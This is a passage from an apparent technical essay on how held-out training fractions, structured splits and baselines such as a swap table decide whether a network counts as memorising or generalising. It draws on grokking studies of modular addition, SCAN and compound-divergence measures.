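The logician Yiannis Moschovakis took the opposite view in *What Is an Algorithm?* (2001). He proposed representing algorithms as mathematical objects called *recursors*. A recursor represents the system of recursive definitions by which a procedure computes its results, and two algorithms are the same if their recursors have the same structure. This criterion is precise, but how it applies depends on which operations we treat as basic. If looking up a pair in a grid counts as one basic operation, the whole table is a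 one-step algorithm. Otherwise, we need to say how the lookup works.

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, found that defining algorithms independently of any level of description leads to pathological results about which ones are equivalent. They therefore use the term "interpretations", which are always defined relative to a chosen level.

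These arguments count against expecting that every network has one correct description, but they do much less to undermine the distinction between a table and a rule. Some people are taller than others even though there is no exact height at which a person becomes tall. Similarly, a network with one stored exception is plainly different from one with 25. We need a way to say how table-like a network is.

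### Differences of degree

Column addition is an algorithm that contains a small lookup table. A child who adds two-digit numbers this way uses a memorised table of the 100 sums of single digits and a rule for carrying. A table of sums for every pair of numbers from 0 to 99 would need 10,000 entries. We can also compress a table by using regularities in it, such as a + b = b + a, and with enough regularities it becomes difficult to say why the result isn't a rule.

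In Evans's list, each state is used for one sentence, while in the compositional theory each is used for ten. This suggests measuring a network by how many of its answers depend on each stored item, and whether that dependence persists after revision. Each item in a pure table for addition modulo 113 is used for one pair, and nearly all the items in the version that uses a + b = b + a are used for two. In the counting network at the same modulus, each hidden unit contributes to thousands of answers. By this measure, a network can fall anywhere between a table and a rule, and parts of the same network can differ in where they fall.

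*Fact Finding* (2023), a series of posts by members of Google DeepMind's interpretability team on how language models recall facts such as which sport an athlete plays, considers how to interpret the other extreme, memorisation. The argument is that if the facts are unrelated, what a model learns about one athlete doesn't help with another. No general property of the inputs then predicts the answers, so intermediate steps that represented such a property would be of little use. We may be able to say what the lookup takes in and returns, but we should not expect its intermediate steps to have separate meanings.

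The answers in modular addition follow a pattern, so an algorithm could have meaningful intermediate quantities that researchers can look for, such as the total angle in the circle network. If a researcher finds such a quantity and changing it changes the answers as predicted, that is strong evidence against a table. Failing to find one is only weak evidence for a table, because the researcher might have been looking for the wrong quantity.

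### Comparing networks without naming their algorithms

Sun and Toneva tried to avoid that difficulty by testing whether two networks work in the same way without first working out how either does. Their principle is that two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Nobody can check every possible network, so they estimate the answer by sampling:

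1. Take two networks, A and B, that perform the same task.
2. Make a variant of A by altering parts that have no effect on how it performs the task.
3. Measure whether the activations of A are closer to those of its variant or to those of B. Two sets of activations are close if a linear transformation can turn each into the other with little error.
4. Do the same starting from B, and repeat the whole procedure many times.

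If A and B work the same way, B should look like another variant of A, and the real variant should be closer only about half the time. If they work differently, the real variant should almost always be closer. Sun and Toneva turn this into a score, where 1 means that B is indistinguishable from a variant of A and 0 means that it can always be distinguished from one.

They first tested the method on networks whose procedures they knew. The task was to check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six programs for it, four that sort the list and two that count, and converted each program into a transformer. From each transformer they made 100 variants with different weights and architectures but the same procedure. All 600 networks were at least 96% accurate. Networks that used the same program scored high against each other. The four sorting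 programs scored 0.43 on average against one another, and sorting scored 0.01 against counting.

The score of 0.43 supports treating sameness as a matter of degree, since the sorting programs differ from one another but are more like each other than like counting. The 600 networks were not strictly extensionally equivalent, because a network that is 96% accurate can make mistakes that others do not. But a few different errors seem unlikely to produce a gap as large as the one between sorting and counting.

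They also tested language models on completing sentences like "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", where the answer is "Mary". Earlier researchers had found that two sizes of GPT-2 use one mechanism for this task and Pythia models of all sizes use another. The scores were consistent with this, averaging 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them.

For modular addition, the natural use would be to compare a network trained on all the pairs with one that had correctly answered thousands of held-out pairs, and with one known to store a table. A high score against one of these would be evidence of a shared procedure, while low scores against both would leave the procedure unknown. Low scores could also mislead, since two networks might encode the same quantities in ways that no linear transformation connects. Making the variants could be difficult in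 small networks, because it requires parts that can change without affecting the answers.

### Matching the criteria to experiments

| Criterion | Experiment on a network | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Acquisition (Evans) | Train on some pairs and test the others | Impossible when training covers every pair |
| Loss (Evans) | Remove a part, or retrain on some pairs, and record which other answers change | Answers can depend on a shared part, such as an embedding, without sharing a rule |
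| Revision (Davies) | Change an internal quantity and check whether the answers change as the algorithm predicts | Some changes, such as swapping output labels, work on any network |
| Representation and algorithm (Marr) | Read the weights and activations to find out how the network encodes and combines numbers | Researchers may not recognise an unfamiliar algorithm |
| Resource use (Pylyshyn) | Find the smallest network that solves the task at each p | Does not show what a larger network does |
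| Shared implementations (Sun and Toneva) | Compare activations with those of networks whose procedure is known | Needs suitable reference networks |

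## How the share of inputs held out changes the verdict

In a test for Evans's evidence from acquisition, the number of input pairs held out can determine whether the network appears to have memorised or generalised. It also changes what a given score means, because when most pairs are in the training set, a lookup table supplemented with a little extra information can get many of the held-out pairs right.

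### Learning time and the minimum training set

Power and colleagues varied the training fraction for the composition of permutations of five objects, a task with 120 × 120 = 14,400 possible pairs. They trained two-layer transformers of width 128 for up to 500,000 steps, with seven random seeds (starting points for the random choices in a run) at each fraction. The networks fitted their training pairs within about 1,000 to 10,000 steps whatever the fraction, but the time to reach 99% accuracy on the held-out pairs rose steeply as the training set shrank. When the training set was around 25% to 30% of the data, removing another 1% of the data lengthened the median time by 40% to 50%. At that rate, going from 30% to 25% would multiply the time by between five and eight.

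If an experimenter trains networks for a fixed number of steps, those trained on more than a threshold share of the inputs will generalise, while those trained on less will seem to have memorised. Training for more steps lowers the threshold.

*Towards Understanding Grokking* (Liu, Kitouni and colleagues, 2022) explained why a network might need some minimum share of the pairs to generalise, however long it trains. The paper used ordinary addition of the numbers 0 to 9 and a network that adds the embeddings of the two numbers before processing the result. If the network has learned that 6 + 8 is 14, and the embeddings of 5 and 9 have the same sum as those of 6 and 8, then it must also answer 14 to 5 + 9, even if it never saw that pair in training, because the rest of the network receives the same input. Training on two pairs with the same answer pushes their embedding sums towards being equal.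 Enough of these equalities force the embeddings to be evenly spaced along a line, and the network then gets every held-out sum right. Liu and colleagues calculated that a random training set usually provides enough equalities once it has about 40% of the 55 distinct pairs, and their trained networks showed a transition to generalisation at about the same fraction.

They also kept the training set at 45 of the 55 pairs and varied the learning rate and weight decay. The resulting maps, called *phase diagrams*, have regions for grokking, memorisation, *comprehension* and *confusion*. In the comprehension region, accuracy on training and held-out pairs becomes high at about the same time. In the confusion region, the network does not fit its training pairs. The share of pairs held out is therefore only one of several settings that determine the outcome.

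### One recipe at several fractions

In *Exploring Grokking*, a student project, Hu, Zhou and Yu (2024) trained a one-layer transformer on between 15% and 90% of the inputs for addition modulo 97. The model was close to the reference network, with the same width, number of heads, learning rate and weight decay. With 15% of the inputs used for training, held-out accuracy was still near zero after 25,000 epochs. With 30%, training accuracy reached 100% after about 200 steps, while held-out accuracy jumped at around step 6,000 and reached 100% at step 9,100. With 45%, the training and held-out accuracy curves looked more alike, though held-out accuracy still lagged.

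They also ran the original code of Power and colleagues, which gives the network a more complicated input. Held-out accuracy began to improve only when around 40% of the inputs were used for training. At 45% and 60%, the networks needed about 6,000 epochs to generalise, and at 75% and 90%, held-out accuracy rose almost as fast as training accuracy. Someone who tried only one of these fractions could conclude that the networks memorise, grok or generalise immediately, depending on the fraction.

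The stopping point matters as much. The one-layer run at 30% would have looked like pure memorisation at step 5,000 and a complete success at step 10,000. Hu and colleagues stopped their comparison of optimisers after 1,800 steps, when that run would have counted as a failure. We also can't tell whether the run at 15% would have generalised after 25,000 epochs. One of the networks that Manir and Rupa trained on 20% of the pairs generalised only after more than 200,000 steps.

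Manir and Rupa also found opposite outcomes at that same 20% in networks with four fully connected layers and no attention. With a width of 256, a learning rate of 0.01 and a weight decay of 0.002, all five runs failed, which Manir and Rupa attribute to weight decay so strong that the networks could not fit the training pairs. With a width of 512, a learning rate of 0.03 and a weight decay of 0.0005, all five grokked, after an average delay of 45,600 steps. The failures belong in the confusion region, so they are not evidence that these networks learned a table rather than an algorithm.

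### Is there a threshold near 40%?

Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did find a common boundary in a much larger sweep, reported in *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*. They trained two-layer transformers of width 128 on addition for 13 prime moduli and ten training fractions, with 50 seeds for each combination. They used AdamW with a weight decay of 1 and stopped at 40,000 steps. They measured how concentrated the variation in the network's activations on held-out pairs was in its five largest directions, which tends to increase when the representation becomes more structured. The transition became sharper as the modulus grew, at a training fraction of about 39%. In a follow-up with six primes between 149 and 397, the estimate was 41.8%.

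These figures don't measure accuracy, so the boundary may not be where the answers become correct. It also isn't a general minimum for addition, because the reference transformer at p = 113 and Hu and colleagues' one-layer network at p = 97 both generalised from 30% of the pairs.

In other experiments at around 40%, the outcome depended heavily on details of training. Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2026), in *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking*, trained a two-layer transformer on addition modulo 97 for 150,000 epochs without weight decay. It did not fully generalise from 40% of the pairs, but it grokked from 45%. Yuandong Tian (2025), in *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking*, trained a network with one hidden layer on 40% of the pairs for p = 71. It grokked with a weight decay of 0.0002 but not without weight decay.

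Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, traced some failures to rounding. They trained a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 200 units on 40% of the pairs for p = 113, without weight decay, and held-out accuracy stayed at chance. Once the correct answer's logit is far above the others, the other terms in the softmax are too small to change the rounded total, so the calculated loss is exactly zero and training no longer adjusts the correct answer's score. They replaced softmax with a function that grows more slowly, which they call StableMax, and the network then generalised from the same 40%, still without weight decay.

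| Study | Modulus | Network | Fraction | Settings and held-out result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | 97 | One-layer transformer | 30% | Weight decay 1: 100% at step 9,100 |
| Tian and colleagues | 97 | Two-layer transformer | 40% | No weight decay: incomplete after 150,000 epochs |
| Yuandong Tian | 71 | One hidden layer | 40% | Weight decay 0.0002: groks. None: does not |
| Prieto and colleagues | 113 | Two hidden layers | 40% | No weight decay: chance with softmax, generalises with StableMax |

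Differences between seeds add further uncertainty. *ILDR (2026)*, which tests a way to detect grokking early, used a single seed at each of four fractions from 20% to 50%. Delays can differ tenfold between seeds of the same recipe, as they did in Manir and Rupa's runs, so one run per fraction could easily put a threshold in the wrong place. Song and Ye compared the network size at which memorising becomes faster with the size at which grokking begins. They repeated this comparison with four seeds for five primes and fractions from 30% to 70%, but could identify both sizes in only 14 of the 25 combinations of prime and fraction. Too few of those were at the larger fractions to draw firm conclusions there.

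### Why the start of training needs a constant share of the grid

*Why Do You Grok?* (Mohamadi, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves a result that helps explain the early failure on held-out pairs. While its weights are still close to their starting values, a wide network behaves approximately like a *kernel method*, so this stage is called the *kernel regime*. A kernel method scores a new input by adding up its similarities to the training inputs, each multiplied by a learned coefficient. The measure of similarity does not depend on the training data.

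The proof uses the fact that one-hot vectors carry no information about order. If we shuffle the rows and columns of the addition grid and rename the answers, the new grid is exactly as hard for a network to learn as the old one. A similarity measure fixed in advance would therefore have to suit all the shuffled grids at once, and a small number of examples cannot make up for its poor fit to most of them. Mohamadi and colleagues proved that, for some constant C that doesn't depend on p, a kernel method of this kind with fewer than C × p² training pairs has an expected squared error at least half that of a network that always outputs zero. Doubling p therefore quadruples the number of pairs required. They also proved that sufficiently wide networks can fit all their training pairs in this regime, so a network can reach 100% on the training set and still do badly on the other pairs.

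The theorem concerns squared error, which can be large even when the network always gives the correct answer the highest score. Mohamadi and colleagues conjecture that a similar limit holds for accuracy, but they have not proved it. They also point out that nobody has shown that training with AdamW, the usual optimiser for these transformers, initially behaves like a kernel method.

Networks can also leave the kernel regime. In the experiments in "Why Do You Grok?", the similarity measure implied by the network barely changed until the network had fitted its training pairs, and then changed drastically. The paper proves that a network with one hidden layer can generalise from roughly p^(5/3) pairs, ignoring logarithmic factors, if it fits the training data by a wide enough margin with small weights. The required share then falls as p grows. The experiments used 2 × p^(5/3) pairs, which is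 41% of the grid at p = 113 and 26% at p = 433. The networks generalised at each size, though more slowly for larger p. Yuandong Tian's analysis gives a lower requirement, of the order of p log p pairs.

*Emergence in non-neural models (2024)* supports the view that the obstacle is the fixed similarity measure. It describes a method that repeatedly revises its similarity measure using the training data and groks addition modulo 59 without gradient descent.

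If the p^(5/3) rule gave the exact minimum, the boundary that Bi and colleagues measured should fall by about 28% between p = 149 and p = 397, but they found no significant drift. Both results can be right because the theorem describes how many pairs are enough for a suitable network, while Bi and colleagues kept their transformer's size and its 40,000 training steps fixed as the problem grew.

### What a table with one extra rule would score

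A table of the training answers that also uses a + b = b + a can answer a held-out pair (a, b) whenever (b, a) is in the training set. Its expected score on a random split follows from three facts:

1. A share 1/p of the held-out pairs have a = b. Swapping the numbers gives the same pair, so the table cannot answer these.
2. For any other held-out pair, the swapped pair is one of the remaining p² − 1 pairs. If f is the training fraction, f × p² of those are in the training set, so the probability that the swapped pair is among them is f × p²/(p² − 1).
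3. Multiplying this by the share of pairs with a ≠ b, which is (p − 1)/p, gives f × p/(p + 1).

The result is almost exactly f. Guessing on the remaining pairs adds less than one percentage point at p = 113, where the baseline looks like this:

| Training fraction | Held-out pairs | Score of the swap table | Pairs it cannot answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 10,854 | 14.9% | about 9,240 |
| 30% | 8,939 | 29.7% | about 6,280 |
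| 50% | 6,385 | 49.6% | about 3,220 |
| 70% | 3,831 | 69.4% | about 1,170 |
| 90% | 1,277 | 89.2% | about 140 |
| 99% | 128 | 98.1% | about 2 |

Not every memorising network reaches this baseline. Manir and Rupa's network did because its design ignores the order of the numbers. A transformer adds a different position vector to each number, so it has to learn that order doesn't matter. The transformer that Hu and colleagues trained on 15% of the pairs scored near zero, well below 15%.

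Only the pairs in the last column test whether a network can do more than swap the inputs. If it answers all the other held-out pairs correctly, its accuracy on the last-column pairs is (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline). A score of 95% therefore means 93% accuracy on those pairs when the training fraction is 30%, but only 54% when it is 90%.

This causes problems for fixed thresholds. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale (2026)* counts a network as having grokked once its held-out accuracy reaches 90%. That is a demanding test when 30% of the inputs are used for training, but the swap table almost passes it when 90% are. Tian and colleagues classify a successful run as comprehension instead of grokking if its held-out accuracy is at least 50% when training accuracy reaches 95%. A network trained on half of an addition grid would already be close to that threshold if it had only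 memorised the training pairs and ignored the order of the numbers.

A perfect score at a fraction of 90% rules out the swap table, which would have to get the remaining 140 or so answers right by chance. It is weaker evidence against a table with slightly more structure. Raising one number by 1 and lowering the other by 1 leaves the sum unchanged, so a table could look up a held-out pair under its swapped version, the two neighbours this relation gives, and their swapped versions. With up to five chances to find the answer, this table would get about 82% of the held-out pairs right at a fraction of 30%, and all of them right in most random splits at 90%. A network would have to learn which numbers are neighbours, so this table is less simple than it looks. Still, it stores thousands of separate answers, and a perfect score at 90% would not distinguish it from a general procedure for addition.

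Liu and colleagues removed the advantage from swapping a and b by treating (a, b) and (b, a) as one item. *Generalization in Neural Networks Through the Lens of Magnitude Potential (2026)* does the same for p = 37, which leaves 703 distinct pairs, and trains on 70% of them.

The same symmetry can also help a network learn the rule. Because x + y = y + x, a random half of the addition grid gives the answers to about 75% of the pairs, and a random 30% gives the answers to 51%. Power and colleagues found that symmetric operations such as x + y tended to need less training data than similar operations such as x − y. When Tian and colleagues put both orders of each pair on the same side of a 50% split, the transformer that had grokked on a random split did not grok.

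### Evidence about a recipe and evidence about a network

A *recipe* here means everything the experimenter fixes before a run, including the architecture, the optimiser, the number of steps and the training fraction. The seed then determines which network the run produces. When a network trained on 30% of the pairs answers the other 8,939 correctly, we have direct evidence about that network and one observation about its recipe.

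A network trained on all 12,769 pairs has no held-out score. One could still infer that it computes a rule because other networks generalised after the same training on fewer pairs. This inference assumes that the training method reliably produces networks that generalise, that it still does so when no pairs are held out, and that this network is typical of those it produces.

Researchers can test the reliability of a recipe by running more seeds. A recipe that works only 55% of the time would succeed in all five of five runs about one time in 20. Fifty successes out of 50 would rule out a success rate below about 94% by the same 1-in-20 standard. The recipe also has to closely match the one used to train the network in question. In the experiments of Prieto and colleagues, replacing softmax with StableMax changed the outcome, so a success with one loss function is poor evidence about networks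 trained with another.

Whether the result extends to 100% is harder to check. Networks usually generalise sooner with more training data, and each additional pair gives a table one more answer to store while the rule stays the same. The idea of a critical dataset size makes this argument more precise. This suggests that training on every pair should favour the rule, but held-out tests become weak near full coverage. At a fraction of 99%, the swap table can answer all but about two of the held-out pairs. An experimenter could train 100 networks, each with a different 1% of the grid held out, keeping both orders of each pair together. Every pair would then be held out once, so the combined results would be good evidence about the training recipe close to full coverage, though not direct evidence about a network trained on every pair.

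When every pair is in the training set, there is also no held-out curve to show when the network changes its method. If such a network memorised first and generalised much later, as the reference networks did, it could score 100% at both epoch 2,000 and epoch 40,000 while using a different procedure at each.

A recipe with a 94% success rate still produces an exception in about one run out of 17. Experiments with held-out inputs can show how common exceptions are, but to identify one among networks trained on the whole grid, we have to examine its activations or weights.

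## How the choice of held-out inputs changes the verdict

Two experimenters who hold out the same number of inputs from the same task can reach opposite verdicts about a network if they choose different inputs. Nearly all the held-out tests described so far used a *random split*. A *structured split* picks the held-out inputs by a rule, such as "every pair that contains a 7". Some structured splits reveal lookup tables that would pass on a random split. Any network would fail on others, even one that had learned to add.

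### Pieces that remain after a random split

A procedure can answer new questions by recombining pieces of old ones. Column addition of two-digit numbers uses pieces of the form "these two digits, with or without a carry coming in, give this digit and this carry". There are 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 of these *digit transitions*, and the 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 contain them all. The rarest are those with a carry coming in, each of which occurs in 45 sums. If an experimenter holds out a random 20% of the sums, the chance that all 45 sums containing a given one of these transitions are held out is below one in 10³¹. Even with only 10% of the sums in training, on average about one of the 200 transitions would be missing.

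In *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs*, Shintani (2026) measured how well recombination works on different splits. (OOD, or out-of-distribution, inputs are unlike those in training.) The test used a simple baseline instead of a network. The baseline collects the digit transitions in the training sums and uses them to work out the held-out sums. A second version also uses a + b = b + a.

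| Held-out sums | Accuracy from digit transitions | Accuracy with a + b = b + a added |
|---|---|---|
| Random 20% | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Certain pairs of ones digits | 0.000 | 0.850 |
| Certain tens digits combined with a carry | 0.000 | 0.701 |
| Chains of carries | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Sums in the opposite order to training | 0.091 | 1.000 |

A perfect score on the random split rules out a table of whole sums. The network could still be using a table of 200 transitions and a method for chaining them, which most people would call column addition. The random split cannot show whether the network has a more general method for adding digits.

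Each structured split tests a narrower assumption. The baseline presumably scores zero on held-out pairs of ones digits because it keeps separate records for each column. A pair such as 3 and 4 still occurs in the tens column of other sums, so a version that pooled the columns would do better. Using a + b = b + a doesn't help with held-out chains of carries, because the reversed sum has the same carries and is therefore also held out.

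### Numbers and answers that never occur in training

Suppose an experimenter trains the reference transformer on addition modulo 113 but holds out all 225 pairs that contain a 7. No training example then uses the embedding of 7. In *Mechanistic Insights into Grokking from the Embedding Layer*, AlquBoj, AlQuabeh and colleagues (2025) write the expected change in an embedding as the sum of a weight decay term and the gradient from the training examples multiplied by the probability that the number appears in a batch. For 7, that probability is zero, so only weight decay acts. At the reference settings, this shrinks the embedding to less than 0.01% of its original size after 10,000 steps.

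The network then has almost no information about which number it has received. If the experimenter had held out both 7 and 8, it would give practically the same answer to 7 + b as to 8 + b, so at least one answer would be wrong. This happens whether the rest of the network implements a lookup table or an algorithm, so failing this split isn't evidence for either.

The training pairs contain enough information to fill the gap, because every row of the addition grid contains each answer exactly once. In the grid for p = 5 without the number 4, the row for 2 is 2, 3, 4, 0, so 2 + 4 must be 1. A person could complete the grid this way, but the network fails because training never connects this reasoning to the embedding of the missing number.

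Holding out all 113 pairs whose *answer* is 7 has a similar effect at the network's output. Every training example has an answer other than 7, so training only ever lowers the score for 7. The experimenter could make either test fair by leaving a few of the affected pairs in training and holding out the rest. This would be Evans's acquisition experiment with a new number instead of a new name.

Less extreme imbalances also matter. AlquBoj and colleagues trained a fully connected network with embeddings on modular arithmetic with p = 97. They set aside a random 20% of the pairs for testing. From the rest, they chose a training set of 30% of all pairs in one of three ways. *Uniform sampling* spread the combinations of a and b evenly, *skewed sampling* favoured some values of a, and *random sampling* did neither. The networks usually generalised sooner with uniform than with random sampling,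 but the difference shrank as the batches grew and had mostly disappeared at 512 pairs per batch. With skewed sampling, the networks fitted the training pairs but generalised poorly. The training set was the same size in all three cases, so a fraction such as "30%" does not fully describe a test.

Their explanation is that a number missing from a batch gets only weight decay in that step. This can't explain differences in the reference setup, where each step uses the whole training set. But a skewed training set would still give the network few examples of some numbers.

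*Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (Swaroop, 2026) balanced the training set by answer instead. Each of the 97 possible answers belongs to 97 pairs, about 29 of which went into the training set. In an ordinary random split, that number would typically vary by four or five in either direction, so this *stratified* split removes only a modest imbalance. These runs alone cannot show whether removing it made a difference.

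A memorising network can score below chance on held-out pairs. When Swaroop's networks first reached 99% accuracy on the training pairs, their average accuracy on the held-out pairs was 0.0000 across 15 seeds, though random guessing would give about 1%. The layout of the grid probably explains this. Each answer occurs once per row and once per column, so the correct answer to a held-out pair (a, b) has never appeared in training with a as the first number or with b as the second. A network that had learned which answers go with which numbers would therefore favour wrong ones. The same networks later reached 99.98% on the held-out pairs.

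### The same sums written with three digits

Shintani also trained networks on all 10,000 two-digit sums, so that no digit transition was missing, and then tested them on longer strings. Each network was a minimal GPT, a transformer that predicts text one character at a time, with one layer, four attention heads and a width of 16. A training example looked like "49+07=056". On average over five seeds, the networks got 92.0% of the 10,000 training sums exactly right, so they hadn't fully learned even the sums they were shown.

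Shintani then wrote the same sums with an extra zero, as in "049+007=0056". The score fell from 0.920 to 0.0008.

A network that did column addition perfectly but located the columns by position would also fail on the longer layout, so this result does not show that the network had stored a table. In the longer layout, most digits move to new positions, which changes the position vectors added to them, and the string extends beyond any position used in training. Training never adjusted the vectors for those last positions, just as it never adjusted the vector for the missing 7. Shintani tried four other treatments of position, including one that left out position information, and none scored above 0.1% on the longer layout. Including the longer layout in training raised that score to 44%, but the score on the original layout fell to 59%.

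The next fault involved two rules that agree throughout the training data. When we add two numbers below 100, the hundreds digit of the answer is 1 if the tens column produced a carry and 0 if it did not. "Write the hundreds digit" and "write whether there was a carry" therefore give the same answer on all 10,000 training sums and can differ only on larger numbers. On three-digit sums, the network scored the digit predicted by the carry rule above the true digit, by average margins of 99 to 288 in three groups of test cases. After Shintani added training examples on which the two rules disagree, the true digit led by 30 to 110. Adding the same number of duplicated old examples instead did not change which digit scored higher.

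This correction alone raised accuracy on three-digit sums to only 2.5–4.5%, because the network often got the upper digits right but the lower ones wrong. Examples that showed the lower digits together with the correct upper digits raised accuracy to 54–70%, compared with 31–42% for a control of equal size. In a larger, two-layer network, 95–97% of the remaining errors with correct upper digits were in the tens digit alone. That digit tended to be too low when the tens column produced no carry and too high when it did. Further training examples aimed at this error raised accuracy on the hardest three-digit sums from 66.4% to 82.2%.

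Given these stages, a near-zero score on three-digit sums means something different from a near-zero score on random two-digit sums. Most of the repairs supplied information that the two-digit sums could not, such as what a hundreds digit above 1 means. Shintani inferred the stages from answers, scores and attention patterns, not from a full analysis of the weights, so the claim that the network used the hundreds position as a carry signal is well supported but not proven.

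### Leaving out a region of the domain

The confusion over the hundreds digit is an example of a general problem. When an experimenter leaves out a whole region of inputs, several simple rules may fit the rest. Suppose each input is a list of values x₁, x₂ and so on, each +1 or −1, and the correct answer is the product x₁x₂. If every training input has x₁ = 1, then x₁x₂ equals x₂ on all of them. A network that learns the simpler rule, x₂, will get every training input right and every held-out input wrong, because held-out inputs have x₁ = −1 and their correct answer is −x₂.

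In *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum* (2023), Abbe, Bengio and colleagues gave theoretical and experimental evidence that several kinds of network, including some transformers, tend to learn the function of lowest *degree* that fits the training data. The degree is the largest number of variables multiplied together in any one term. For example, if the target is x₁x₂, where each variable is 1 or −1, and the experimenter holds out only the inputs where both are −1, then the degree-1 formula x₁ + x₂ − 1 matches the target on all the other inputs but gives −3 instead of 1 on the held-out ones.

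A network with 0% accuracy on such a split has learned a rule other than the intended one. Passing on a well-chosen held-out region is good evidence against a lookup table, but a failure could come from a lookup table, a different rule or an untrained part of the network.

Modular addition allows a split of this kind without untrained symbols. At p = 113, an experimenter could hold out the 3,136 pairs in which both numbers are 57 or more, just under a quarter of the grid. Every number and every answer would still occur in training. A table that used only a + b = b + a would answer none of these pairs, because their reversed versions are also held out. A table that also used neighbouring pairs with the same sum would answer about 7% of them, along the edges of the block, compared with more than 99% on a random split of the same size. A network that answered the whole block correctly would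 therefore have passed a much harder test.

### SCAN

Researchers in language processing had a similar dispute over a different finite task. Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, created SCAN, a set of 20,910 commands made from 13 words. A network has to translate each command into a sequence of actions. For example, "jump left" becomes a left turn and a jump, and "jump thrice" becomes three jumps. Lake and Baroni trained recurrent networks, which read a command one word at a time, and compared 180 designs with five runs each. The next table shows results for the best design overall and the best design on each split.

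| Split | Held-out commands | Best overall | Best on this split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 20% | 99.7% | 99.8% |
| Length | Those needing 24 or more actions | 13.8% | 20.8% |
| "Turn left" | All longer commands containing "turn left" | 90.0% | 90.3% |
| "Jump" | All longer commands containing "jump" | 0.08% | 1.2% |

The networks still scored about 93% on a random split when the training set contained only 4% of the commands, which a table of whole commands could not do. But Lake and Baroni found that in the 2% split, every part of a held-out command that contained no "and" or "after" also appeared in the training set, eight times on average. The networks mostly had to join familiar parts, much as Shintani's baseline joined familiar digit transitions.

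In the last two splits, the networks practised one command, "turn left" or "jump", only by itself and saw every other command in full. The results differ because the action of turning left also occurs in the answers to commands such as "walk left", so the networks saw it in many contexts, while the jumping action occurred only in the answer to "jump". Unlike a number held out entirely, "jump" did have a trained representation, but it was not close to those of similar words. On a similarity scale where 1 is identical, the closest command to "run" was "look", at 0.73, while the closest to "jump" was "run", at 0.15.

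When Lake and Baroni added a few longer "jump" commands to the training set, accuracy on the others rose gradually, reaching 38.3% with eight added commands, 77.8% with 16 and 88.4% with 32. Someone who had learned a rule for "twice" should need at most one or two examples. A pure table of commands would show no improvement, so these networks were somewhere between a rule and a table.

Even a high exact accuracy could hide odd gaps that were obvious from the list of errors. In a typical run on the "turn left" split, all 45 errors were on commands that joined another instruction to a plain "turn left" or to "turn left thrice". For example, the network handled "jump right and turn left twice" correctly but failed on "jump right and turn left".

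*Jump to better conclusions* (2018), a reply to Lake and Baroni's SCAN paper, argued that SCAN does not necessarily test for strong generalisation. *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018), a follow-up by Lake, Baroni and João Loula, held out new combinations, such as "jump around right", of words that the network already knew in several contexts. According to *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), this gave considerably more evidence of systematic generalisation, though Loula and colleagues still concluded that the networks did not learn compositionally. Convolutional networks did better than recurrent ones, but their errors followed no consistent pattern.

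Later systems overcame the failures. *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019) reports that a new architecture performed much better than other recurrent networks. In 2022, Denny Zhou and colleagues reported that a large language model solved at least 99% of the commands on every SCAN split, including the length split, after being shown 14 examples of how to break a command into steps. The word "jump" appears many times in such a model's training text, so its success is little evidence of what a small network can learn from SCAN alone. It does show that the original failures were due to particular networks and training methods, not a limit on neural networks in general.

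### Measuring how unfamiliar a split is

The "jump" split mixes two difficulties, because the network has seen little of the word itself and little of its combinations. Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2019) separated them in *Measuring Compositional Generalization*. They call the basic pieces of an example *atoms* and the ways of combining them *compounds*. If the training set contains "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?", a suitable test question is "Who produced Inception?", which combines familiar pieces in a new way. A good split should keep the frequencies of atoms similar in training and testing while making the frequencies of compounds very different.

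They measure both differences with one formula. Let pₖ be the share of item k in the training set and qₖ its share in the test set. Then

divergence = 1 − Σₖ pₖ^α × qₖ^(1−α).

The result is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the two sets have no items in common. For atoms, α is 0.5, which requires the shares to match closely. For compounds, α is 0.1, so the result depends mostly on whether a compound occurs in training at all. A compound that makes up half of the test set adds 0.5 to the sum if it also makes up half of the training set, 0.34 if it makes up only 1%, and nothing if it is absent. With α at 0.5, the 1% case would add only 0.07.

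A random split of SCAN has a compound divergence of 0.047, and a split by answer length has 0.437. Keysers and colleagues searched for splits with the highest possible compound divergence while keeping atom divergence at or below 0.02, and reached about 0.735. They also built a dataset of 239,357 questions about films, people and companies, whose most divergent splits reached about 0.70. Across three network architectures, accuracy fell steeply as compound divergence rose. According to *-CFQ* (2020), later work found the same relationship in architectures designed for this kind of generalisation.

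*Compositional Generalization and Natural Language Variation* (2020) adapts the method to datasets written by people rather than generated by a program, and requires every atom to occur at least once in training. This rule excludes tests on a 7 that never appears in training. The SCAN result for "jump" shows that one occurrence may not be enough.

Compound divergence depends on the choice of atoms and compounds. In addition modulo 113, if numbers are the atoms and pairs are the compounds, as is the obvious choice, every split has a divergence of 1, whether random or structured, because no pair can be in both the training set and the held-out set. In two-digit addition, a random split has a divergence near zero if digits are the atoms and digit transitions are the compounds, but a divergence of 1 if whole sums are the compounds. The choice is a guess about which pieces a network might store,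 so the divergence measures a split's difficulty only for networks that store those pieces.

### One network, two composition splits

Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, looked inside a network to find out why it passed one split and failed another. The task was to combine two facts, such as "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle was born in 1964", to complete "Barack's wife was born in". They invented 2,000 entities, each with 20 random facts, and divided the 40,000 facts into a main group (95%) and a small group (5%). They trained an eight-layer transformer on all the single facts and on a random selection of combined facts, all built from the main group.

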